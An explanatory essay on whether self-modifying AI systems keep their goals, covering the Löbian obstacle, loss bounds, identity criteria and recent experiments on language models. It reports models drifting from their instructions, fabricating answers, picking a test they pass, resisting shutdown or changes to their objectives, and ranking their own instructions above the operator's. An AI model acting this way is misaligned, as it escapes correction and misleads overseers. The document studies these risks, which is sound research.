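The agent wants to press a button and doesn't care when. It can press the button now or wait, in which case it will be in the same situation at the next step, with the same code. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a sound argument that some later version will. It concludes that the button will be pressed eventually either way, so it waits. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

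Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. An agent that uses ZFC avoids it because of the Löbian obstacle: the agent can't prove that its successor's reasoning is reliable, so it can't justify waiting, and it presses the button. Any solution to the obstacle therefore has to let agents trust their successors enough to approve good rewrites without letting them put off their work forever.

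### Repairs, and what they cost

The simplest repair gives each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC. T₁ is T₀ plus the assumption that everything provable in T₀ is true, T₂ is T₁ plus the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, because T₇ includes the assumption that everything provable in T₆ is true.

After seven rewrites, the agent's successor is using T₀ and can't justify further rewrites this way. Successor D's fifty edits would have required the original lake AI to start with T₅₀. Each version can also prove less than the one before, which is odd for a series of improvements.

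Fallenstein later found an infinite sequence of theories that prove only true statements, in which each theory can prove that the next is reliable about statements of a certain form. An agent can move along this sequence forever. The statements must have the form "X holds at every time", where a computer can check X for any given time. "There will be at least 2,000 trout in the lake every day" could qualify if the AI's model of the lake is computable. "One day there will be 10,000 trout in the lake" does not have this form.

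Many goals that don't seem to fit this form can be rewritten to fit it. If an agent discounts the future, everything after a given day can add only a limited amount to its total utility, and this limit shrinks towards zero as the day gets later. Fallenstein and Soares use this to turn a comparison between two infinite totals into a series of claims about finite periods. This works only if the agent's utilities and discount factors are computable.

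Other researchers replaced proof with probability. *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for researchers, explains that this work began in formal logic because logic had well-developed tools for self-reference and probability theory did not. Jessica Taylor, Paul Christiano and Fallenstein helped supply the missing tools. But probability alone does not remove the danger of too much trust. Fallenstein and Soares report that an early system of Christiano's, designed to avoid the Löbian obstacle, ran into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

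A property "tiles" if agents that have it pass it on to their successors. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. They credit Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Such an agent can accept a successor it expects to do well, without proving that the successor will never make a mistake.

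Their theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy using its starting beliefs, instead of choosing afresh as it learns more. According to *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up to their work, the theorem shows that this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The theorem assumes that the agent's starting beliefs are coherent and that the agent is logically omniscient, meaning it knows everything that follows from what it knows. But a logically omniscient lake AI with its successor's code could work out what the successor would do in any situation, so assuming omniscience removes much of the difficulty that makes Vingean reflection necessary.

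The follow-up tries to avoid this assumption by using logical induction, which assigns something like probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. *Math for AI safety* (2026) compares these probabilities to stock prices on a market that stays open while a slow process proves more and more theorems. Under the follow-up's conditions, any advantage that the agent mistakenly sees in modifying itself shrinks towards zero on average over time.

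But the average can shrink to zero even if the mistakes never stop. Suppose the lake AI misjudges a self-modification on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. It is wrong on only 100 of the first 10,000 days, and the proportion keeps falling, but a single mistake could lead it to install a successor that drains the lake.

Researchers have also recently set more modest aims. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the Löbian obstacle prevents an agent from fully certifying a redesigned successor, and settles for approximate trust over a limited period. It argues that self-improving systems lack an accurate model of how they process inputs, make mistakes and respond to their own modifications. *Abram Demski*, a page from the research mentorship programme MATS, describes a project that represents human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and AI progress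 as another, and asks when one inductor should trust the other. None of this work yet lets an agent with limited computing power certify an endless series of smarter successors.

Some researchers doubt that the problem needs a special solution. Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* presents the argument that a human-level reasoner would handle self-improvement correctly as an ordinary decision under logical uncertainty. People choose doctors and business partners, for example, without proving anything about them. If so, researchers would probably solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, or could safely leave it to such an AI. But leaving it to an AI is safe only if the AI already has the right values, so the lake's owners would still have to check the first system themselves.

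### What the proofs take for granted

In these models, the parent and the successor have the same goal, written in the same language. In Fallenstein and Soares's proof, the parent values installing a successor by averaging the expected utilities of the successor's later actions. To use the successor's proofs, the parent has to assume that the successor scores those actions by a function that continues the parent's. If the lake AI counts all trout and the successor counts only long ones, this assumption is false and the proof fails.

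The models therefore assume an account of what it takes to preserve a goal. They address whether an agent can trust a successor that has the same goal and the same standard of proof. They can't be used to show that two different goal sentences, or the same sentence in two different world models, express the same goal. If the new world model distinguishes hybrids from pure native trout, the lake AI could prove that a successor would maximise the number of pure natives, but without an added premise about how to translate the goal, it couldn't prove that this was what its old goal meant.

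The same gap explains how D could go wrong even with a proof for every edit. D's edits changed its utility function, so each proof would use the function D had at the time, and the fifty proofs would protect the original goal no better than the fifty approvals did. If all fifty proofs used the original function instead, together they would show that the final system served the original goal at least as well as the fallbacks did.

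Successor B raises the opposite problem. It makes every choice that the old goal requires, but its network doesn't search for proofs, so the lake AI couldn't reason from a rule for accepting proofs. The lake AI would have to prove directly that the network would choose well for any sensor readings. In principle, it could even approve the clear-water successor if it could prove that the trout would do well, although such a proof might be easier to find for a successor that shared its goal.

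### Small errors that grow

Everitt and colleagues' theorem assumes that realistic agents always choose the best available action. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) extend the same model to agents that fall slightly short of that standard, and find that the outcome depends heavily on how they fall short.

Suppose the lake AI can score at most 1 a year and has a discount factor γ of 0.9, so the highest possible total is 10. Its optimisation is imperfect, and it may choose any option whose total is within ε = 0.1 of the best. One option is to install a successor that will run the lake perfectly for 44 years and then let every fish die. Discounted to today, all the years after year 44 are worth only 10 × 0.9⁴⁴, or about 0.097. That loss is smaller than ε, so the AI may install the successor.

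If the AI hadn't modified itself, it wouldn't have let the fish die in year 45. It would have noticed that the loss had reached 10, a hundred times its tolerance. The successor doesn't notice because it no longer applies that standard.

In general, after *t* steps an imperfect optimiser that can modify itself may lose up to about

min(ε / γᵗ⁻¹, 1 / (1 − γ))

of the value it could still have achieved from then on. The first expression grows exponentially, and the second is the most there is to lose. In the example, the possible loss is 0.29 at step 11, 0.82 at step 21 and 2.4 at step 31, and it reaches the full 10 at step 45. An agent that discounts the future less takes longer to get there. With γ at 0.99 and a tolerance that is still 1 per cent of the maximum, the limit is about 460 steps away.

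Imperfect knowledge doesn't have this effect. Suppose an agent optimises perfectly, but its utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step. It may overrate a bad plan and underrate the best one by up to ε / (1 − γ) each, so it loses at most 2ε / (1 − γ). If ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.9, that is 0.2 out of a possible 10, and the limit is the same at every later step. The error does not build up because the agent never installs a successor that is worse by its own slightly mistaken function. Tětek and colleagues prove similar results for agents with a slightly wrong world model or discount factor.

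This is reassuring only if the error is small in every situation. For the successor that valued sonar echoes, the error became huge once it could fake them, so the limit could be as large as the total at stake. Any error in optimisation also makes exponential loss possible again, and real systems of any complexity will probably have some.

Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can make any modification at any time and that, as in Everitt and colleagues' theorems, its modifications don't directly affect its surroundings or its utility. They also assume that the agent runs indefinitely, discounts exponentially, scores between 0 and 1 at each step, and is separate from its environment except for special actions that modify the agent. In their model, no human can correct the agent, and its errors have a fixed maximum size. The analysis covers the worst case within that limit.

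The last assumption probably matters most, because the lake AI in the example happens to pick the worst successor its tolerance permits. Tětek and colleagues say that real agents need not do so badly. If errors were random, few might lead to a successor that behaved well for 44 years and then abandoned the fish. But an untrustworthy suggester might look for one.

Owners who checked only the discounted total would miss it too. They could ask what the successor would do in year 45 and judge that action by how much the trout would matter then. This check wouldn't catch every failure. *The Self-Improvement Problem* also finds that a gap between a proxy and the real objective can make a system's true performance decline, even if the system never modifies its goals.

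### When the system can rewrite the test

So far, the test for a good successor has stayed fixed while the system changed. Pu and colleagues warn that if a self-improving system also revises its evaluation criteria, its scores may rise only because it is measuring something else. Changing how it improves itself may also invalidate earlier checks.

Perrier represents this problem with matrices. A list of numbers describes the system's state, and an update matrix U turns the present state into the next one. A criterion of identity is another matrix, Π, which keeps the part of the state that is supposed to make the system the same and discards the rest. The criterion survives the update if the two matrices commute (UΠ = ΠU), so that selecting the important part and then updating it gives the same result as updating the whole state and then selecting the important part.

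Perrier's paper is abstract, but an example with two numbers can illustrate it. Let the lake AI's state be the weights it gives to trout and to fishing revenue, initially (100, 20). The criterion "weight on trout" is the matrix with rows [1, 0] and [0, 0], which turns (100, 20) into (100, 0). Suppose each update moves 5 per cent of the trout weight to revenue. The update is then the matrix with rows [0.95, 0] and [0.05, 1], which turns (100, 20) into (95, 25).

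Picking out the trout weight first gives (100, 0), which the update turns into (95, 5). Updating first gives (95, 25), and picking out the trout weight then leaves (95, 0). The results differ by the 5 units that the update moved from concern for trout to interest in revenue. The matrices don't commute, so the trout criterion does not survive.

Two other updates show what this condition leaves out.

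| Update | Rows of the matrix | (100, 20) becomes | Does the trout criterion survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move 5 per cent of the trout weight to revenue | [0.95, 0], [0.05, 1] | (95, 25) | No |
| Triple the revenue weight | [1, 0], [0, 3] | (100, 60) | Yes |
| Delete the trout weight | [0, 0], [0, 1] | (0, 20) | Yes |

An update that removes all concern for trout meets the criterion, because both orders of operation then give (0, 0). So does an update that triples the weight on revenue, although it changes how the AI trades the two off. But an update that keeps 95 per cent of the AI's concern for trout fails. The commuting condition guarantees only that the division between the trout weight and everything else stays the same. An engineer can then still ask how much the system cares about trout, but it may no longer care at all.

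Perrier distinguishes weak self-modification, which leaves some criterion of identity intact, from strong self-modification, which also changes the distinctions the system uses to tell its parts apart. The update that moves weight from trout to revenue is strong, because neither the trout part nor the revenue part commutes with it. Perrier argues that no criterion would survive every possible update to a superintelligence that could modify every part of itself. Its identity would then depend on which criterion someone chose to hold fixed. By this standard, the Darwin Gödel Machine does not achieve strong self-modification, because part of its evaluation stays fixed.

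However, a system may never make some of the updates it could make. A realistic agent, for example, refuses changes that count as losses under its current utility function. A criterion might therefore survive every update such an agent makes, even if other possible updates would break it.

The formalism also doesn't determine which criterion to use. For example, the matrix with rows [0, 0] and [1, 1] adds the two weights and puts the total in the second place, so it turns (100, 20) into (0, 120). It commutes with the update that moves weight from trout to revenue, because the total is always 120. After fifty of these updates, the trout weight is about 8 and the revenue weight about 112. A system free to choose its own test could adopt "total weight" and truthfully report that every update had preserved its criterion.

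The algebra doesn't make the trout criterion better than the total. Perrier allows Π to stand for a pattern of behaviour, a causal history or some other standard, so someone who had already chosen one of these could try to use the formalism to track it. It would be a mistake to choose a criterion because it commutes with the update, since the update would then determine the test it had to pass.

Putting the test beyond the system's reach is one way to stop it from choosing. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators* would prefer research on systems with a "fixed meta level", a part of the learning algorithm that stays the same while the rest of the AI becomes very powerful. The lake's owners could keep their test in such a part, or on a separate machine. But if the AI's new world model describes biomass and genes instead of fish, somebody will have to translate the test before anyone can apply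 it. If the AI translates it, the AI can still change what the test measures without altering the original.

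## What do experiments on current AI systems show?

Recent experiments on language models each measure some of what the three criteria require, such as the words a model uses for its values or the choices it makes under pressure. The changes they study are much smaller than replacing a planner or a world model. Most of the experiments changed only a prompt, a program or a conversation, not the model's parameters.

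### Value words over many rewrites

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a language model receives before a conversation. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, six models wrote their own, starting from an empty prompt. In every round, the model drafted a new version, tested it in conversations, and then either adopted it or declared that it had finished. The researcher gave the model no goal in some runs, told it to make itself happier in others, and asked for a "better" version in the rest. Each model did three runs under each of these conditions, for a total of 54. Most runs could last up to 20 rounds, but the researcher let one run of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, continue for 101.

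Clarity, curiosity and honesty each appeared as values in at least five of every model's nine runs, and GPT-4o still used this vocabulary after 101 rounds. But in 22 of the 54 runs, the model dropped at least one of four groups of words (for honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty) that had been in an earlier version of its prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 once cut its prompt to eight words: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." It had removed the words for helpfulness, but in its own tests it found no loss of ability compared with a 50-word version.

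These counts measure stored text, the only thing that Successor A keeps. To test whether the rewriting improved anything, the study sampled rounds from the runs that asked for a better version and generated new answers to the model's own test questions under the old and new prompts. The same model then picked the better answer without being told which prompt had produced it, and its choice counted only if it stayed the same when the answers swapped places. For GPT-4o, none of 20 comparisons produced a stable choice, although about 30 per cent of the distinct words in its prompt were typically new each round. GPT-5.1 chose the older prompt's answer in 8 of 18 comparisons and the newer prompt's in only 3.

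This test measures the quality of answers, so it can't show whether the models' values changed. Two equally good answers can reflect different priorities.

Another result suggests why the value words lasted. Five of the models were also asked about their values without any self-written prompt, and each model's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to any other model's. The parameters never changed during the runs, so they may have produced the same words in every round, whatever the previous prompt contained. This resembles Goertzel's idea of a goal that grows back after someone deletes the text. If so, the 101 rounds are evidence that one unchanged model kept describing itself in the same way, but only weak evidence that a value survived 101 modifications. A better test would start with a value that the model doesn't usually express and measure how long it lasted.

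### When agents can edit their stated values

A value statement can affect what an agent does. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) had Claude Opus 5 improve a program over 15 sessions, with a short statement of values in the model's instructions. They based four statements on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values. For example, the "openness" statement told the agent to prefer bold changes, and the "conservation" statement told it to reuse proven approaches. One control had no values in the instructions, and the other had irrelevant text of similar length. The researchers ran each version ten times.

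In the main experiments, the software restored the original statement before every session. On a programming contest problem about drawing a polygon, the openness agents averaged 571,927 points and the conservation agents averaged 511,544. Every conservation agent ended up with a program that searched the map column by column, while every openness agent ended up with one that used a less restricted method. These differences show that the agents were using the statement, unlike Successor A.

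Liang and colleagues then let the agents edit their statements. The gap between the highest and lowest of the six average scores fell by about two thirds, from 60,383 points to 20,391. The openness agents' average fell to 557,242, and the conservation agents' average rose to 536,851. On a preliminary reading, most of the edited statements had become very specific to the task. They also tended to grow to several times their original length.

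The experiment measured scores, and two agents can get similar scores with different priorities, so the results don't establish that the agents' values had converged. The conservation agents may have given up their caution, or they may have kept it and added technical advice that mattered more. Giving the edited statements to fresh agents working on other tasks could distinguish these possibilities, but Liang and colleagues did not do this.

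It is also unclear whether caution was a final goal for these agents. If an agent thought its real aim was a high score, it might have dropped caution as a poor way to get one, in which case its plan changed but its values did not.

### An identity that no longer governs the agent

In February 2026, a personal assistant called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, answered an ordinary greeting by referring to Paul as somebody else. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, traced the fault to the software that ran the assistant. The software put a description of Paul in the system prompt when a session began but left it out when the session resumed. The model still had the earlier conversation, in which it had been Paul, but its system prompt no longer identified it as Paul.

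In an experiment that reproduced the fault, 37 of 40 sessions went wrong after one or more automated check-in messages. In those sessions, the agent treated Paul as another person, failed to recognise that the user was talking to it, or replied with a code meant for the check-ins. None of 20 sessions went wrong when the software supplied the description on every turn. The number of check-ins made little difference, since all ten sessions with only one check-in failed.

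The record still had some influence. The agent kept the persona in all 20 sessions where it had a conversation with many details about Paul before the description disappeared and no check-in came in between. Restoring the description also brought the persona back in all ten sessions.

A user might easily have missed the change. Ten agents without the description all behaved normally when the user's message did not mention Paul by name, but all ten identified themselves as Claude when asked who was speaking. In another test, after the user corrected the agent and ordinary conversation resumed, only 1 of 18 agents still spoke as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 whose description had never gone missing. Fraile Navarro revised the coding scheme used for these counts after the coders disagreed, but the original scheme gave a similar result, 0 of 18 against 15 of 17.

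The experiment bears on the content criterion, which requires a representation to steer the system and not just be present in it. It is close to a real case of Successor A, although it concerns identity instead of goals. An agent that speaks as Claude may still care about everything it cared about as Paul. If Paul's description had told the agent to protect trout, researchers would have had to test separately whether it still protected them. The experiment also used only one model and one software system.

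### Drift in what agents do

Studies of goal drift come closer to the functionalist criterion because they examine an agent's actions. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 12 programming tasks in a row, under a system prompt that favoured one value over another. In some conditions, comments in the code argued for the opposite value. Each model had ten runs per condition.

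In one condition, the agent's instruction was to make a payment service faster by skipping a repeated security check, while the comments were in favour of keeping the check. By the ninth task, GPT-5 mini broke its instruction every time. The other two models mostly obeyed. When the prompt required the check and the comments were in favour of speed, all three models mostly kept the check. In a separate test, GPT-5 mini followed an instruction to export user records without anonymising them until comments in favour of privacy appeared, and then almost always broke it. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted the other way and left records unanonymised when its prompt required anonymity.

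Whether GPT-5 mini lost its values depends on which values it had to begin with. It drifted from the values in its prompt, but it may have moved closer to those it learned in training, because Saebo and colleagues think its training gave it a strong preference for security and privacy.

The model may not have changed its values. Its parameters and instructions were the same at the ninth task as at the first, and it may always have been disposed to disobey after reading enough warnings. Under the functionalist criterion, such a disposition is part of the model's values from the start, even if it takes nine tasks to appear. Some of the violations may also have been mistakes. In one set of runs without hostile comments, a second model looking for deliberate violations did not confirm those an automatic check had found. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an observer may be unable to tell from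 behaviour alone whether an agent has a different goal or has reasoned badly.

An agent can also pick up drift from a record of what another agent did. The agents in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) had to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund. Recent models kept to this goal when pressed to abandon it. But if they received the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued in the same direction. A lake AI that gave its logs to a successor might pass on its mistakes, even if the successor's instructions contained the right goal.

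Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, tried to detect drift automatically while the model Qwen3-8B repeatedly improved its work on 189 tasks, for up to 20 rounds each. Their Goal Drift Index combines changes in the outputs' meaning, statistical distribution, structure and vocabulary, with meaning weighted most (0.38) and vocabulary least (0.12). The average index was 0.320 for programming, 0.330 for mathematics and 0.354 for truthfulness questions, all below the alarm threshold of 0.44. By the researchers' measures, quality improved by 18.3 per cent in programming, 16.8 per cent in mathematics and 3.8 per cent in truthfulness.

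The model broke none of the rules set for programming and mathematics, but it committed 170 violations on the truthfulness tasks, including 91 fabrications. A low average index therefore did not mean that the model was behaving as intended. The index measures how far outputs have moved, but a fabricated answer may differ from a true one by only a name or a date, and a much better program may look nothing like the one it replaces. The index is therefore weak evidence about whether the system still has the same goal. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for how often the process settled down, reporting 27.5 per cent of tasks in one place and 91.5 per cent in another.

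### A preference passed on through numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment. The researchers prompted a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any reference to the trait from the data, then trained a "student" model on it. The student came to prefer owls too. This happened mainly when both models had started as the same base model.

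Cloud and colleagues explained this mathematically. If two models start with the same parameters, then under certain conditions, training one on the other's outputs moves its parameters in a similar direction, even if the outputs have nothing to do with owls. Blank and colleagues found that a prompt such as "You love cats" mostly shifts the teacher's internal activity in one direction, and that training on the numbers gives the student a similar shift. The shift that corresponds to loving cats leaves different traces in the numbers depending on the model, so a student built on a different model from the teacher's has trouble learning it.

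A teacher model can sometimes pass a preference to a student that doesn't share its origin. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compared many pairs of small models. When teacher and student were copies of the same model, the student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did in 97 per cent of runs. In those runs, the probability of naming the animal rose by a median of 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had started from different parameters and seen their training data in a different order, only 19 per cent of runs met the same criterion, and the median increase was 0.8 points.

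The effect can also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a student model with its usual system prompt. When tested with the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in up to 50.4 per cent of its answers about favourite animals. Without a system prompt, it did so in about 13 per cent, not far above the 8.9 per cent before training. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters instead of a small add-on, but Tang and colleagues observed it after full training in a much smaller model.

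These experiments test for the dependence on a predecessor that the causal-lineage criterion requires and Successor C lacks. If the teacher had loved cats, a student of the same origin would probably have preferred cats too. But it is debatable whether this was the right kind of process, since the teacher never tried to pass on its preference and nobody approved the change in the student. Parfit's wide version, which accepts any reliable cause, might count the preference as inherited where the effect is reliable, but a version that requires endorsement would not.

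The experiments also give engineers a reason to track a model's ancestry. Suppose the lake AI has developed a bias towards fish in the deep bays, and it writes pump schedules to train a successor built on the same base model. The bias could pass to the successor even if no schedule mentions fish, so an engineer who read only the training data would have no reason to suspect it.

### Teaching a model what "I" refers to

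In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) studied how a model's idea of itself affects what it tries to preserve. They trained five versions of each of five open-weight models. Each version learned a different meaning of "I": its parameters, the process now running, the whole family of related models, the model's goal, or its preferences. The goal version learned that "You ARE your objective", that any system pursuing the same objective is also "you", and that "you" end when no system pursues it.

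Each version learned from 1,200 short exchanges about identity. Hao and Ho filtered out any that stated or implied a preference, an intention or a value judgement. A model could learn from the exchanges what would count as ceasing to exist, but not that it should avoid this.

They then described situations to the models and asked them to choose. In one, the model had to decide whether another deployment with exactly the same parameters, memories, objective and preferences was itself. In another, an operator proposed to shut the model down and give its work to that copy. In a third, the model was building a more capable successor that did not yet have an objective or an idea of itself. The model could train the successor to see itself as the model's continuation, to put the model's instructions above the operator's, or to follow the operator. The table gives average percentages across the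 five models.

| What "I" refers to | Counts an exact copy as itself | Accepts replacement by the copy | Makes the successor its continuation | Has the successor follow the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | under 1 | 47 | 4 | 96 |
| Parameters | 70 | 74 | 11 | 85 |
| Running process | 0 | 11 | 10 | 86 |
| Model family | 39 | 74 | 48 | 43 |
| Goal | 80 | 95 | 44 | 46 |
| Preferences | 83 | 84 | 43 | 41 |

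The goal-identified models made the successor their continuation 44 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the untrained models. In another 10 per cent of cases they put their own instructions above the operator's, which the untrained models never did. Their answers about copies also mostly fit what they had learned. If a model is its goal, it loses nothing when it is shut down and an identical copy takes over, and these models accepted that arrangement 95 per cent of the time. A model that identified with its running process would end whether or not a copy took over, and it usually refused.

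The results on goals themselves are less clear. Hao and Ho report that when an operator proposed replacing a model's objective, the goal-identified models refused more often than the untrained ones, by 8 percentage points. But the rates they list for the individual models average about 69 percent for both groups. The goal-identified version refused more often in two of the five models and less often in the other three, and one of those three comparisons is nearly useless because the untrained model gave a decision in only 9 of 64 attempts. By the same figures, models that identified with their running process refused about 85 percent of the time, more often than the goal-identified models.

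The option behind the 44 per cent figure trained the successor to understand itself as the model's continuation but didn't specify what the successor would want, so the figure doesn't measure how often a model passed on its goal either. In another scenario that tested this directly, the goal-identified models gave the successor their own objective in 98 per cent of cases. On a similar question about preferences, the untrained models also passed on their own 98 per cent of the time.

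Three of the models also had to configure a successor for an unrelated system. After the goal training, they gave the successor that system's existing objective in 83 to 100 per cent of cases. The models may therefore have been following a general rule that successors should keep their predecessors' objectives, with no special concern for the models' own objectives.

Hao and Ho also trained each version only once, with a single random seed, so another run might give different numbers. The models chose between fixed options in imaginary situations, and another language model classified their answers. None of the models had tools or could act on its choice. The experiment therefore measured stated preferences, and a model that chooses to make a successor its continuation in a scenario might act differently when actually training one. Hao and Ho describe making the successor a continuation as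 going against the operator's instruction, but the scenario gave the model the authority to decide.

Even much better evidence of this kind would show only how a self-description affects a model's choices, not which criterion of preserved values is correct. The same five models took on five incompatible ideas of what they were, depending on which exchanges they learned from. Someone who grew up believing that the soul is in the heart might refuse a heart transplant, but their refusal would not be evidence about where the soul is. Similarly, a lake AI that identified with its parameters might resist retraining that left its concern for trout intact, and one that identified with its model family might accept a successor that cared only about fishing revenue. An engineer would need to know about these tendencies, but would still have to check separately whether each successor had kept the original's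 values.

### Comparing the three criteria on one modification

To compare the criteria directly, researchers would have to apply all three to the same change. If the lake AI replaced its goal file and planner with a single network, as in the case of Successor B, the researchers would need to keep a working copy of the original for comparison.

To test the functionalist criterion, researchers would offer the original and modified systems the same choices and record what each believed about its options. The choices would have to show how each system weighed frogs against trout and how much risk it would accept. Some would also have to involve simulated abilities that the original never had.

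To test the content criterion, researchers would look inside both systems for a state that tracks living native trout, then alter it to see whether each system's plans change. They would also need unclear cases, such as hybrids, to check that the state still refers to the same fish.

Testing the causal-lineage criterion requires several originals. The researchers could build three, one that cared about trout, one about carp and one about frogs, and modify them all in the same way. If each successor shared its predecessor's goal, that would be good evidence that the goal had been passed on. If all three cared about trout, the goal must have come from somewhere else, such as the new network's training data. The researchers would also need to show each original the likely results and record whether it approved of the whole change. They would also need to include a system like Successor C, built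 independently with the same goal.

They would have to repeat all this with many random seeds, and with modifications designed to make the criteria give conflicting results, such as one that leaves the goal file in place but disconnects it from the planner. They would then have to observe the successors in situations that none of the tests had covered, and record which measurements had best predicted what happened to the fish.
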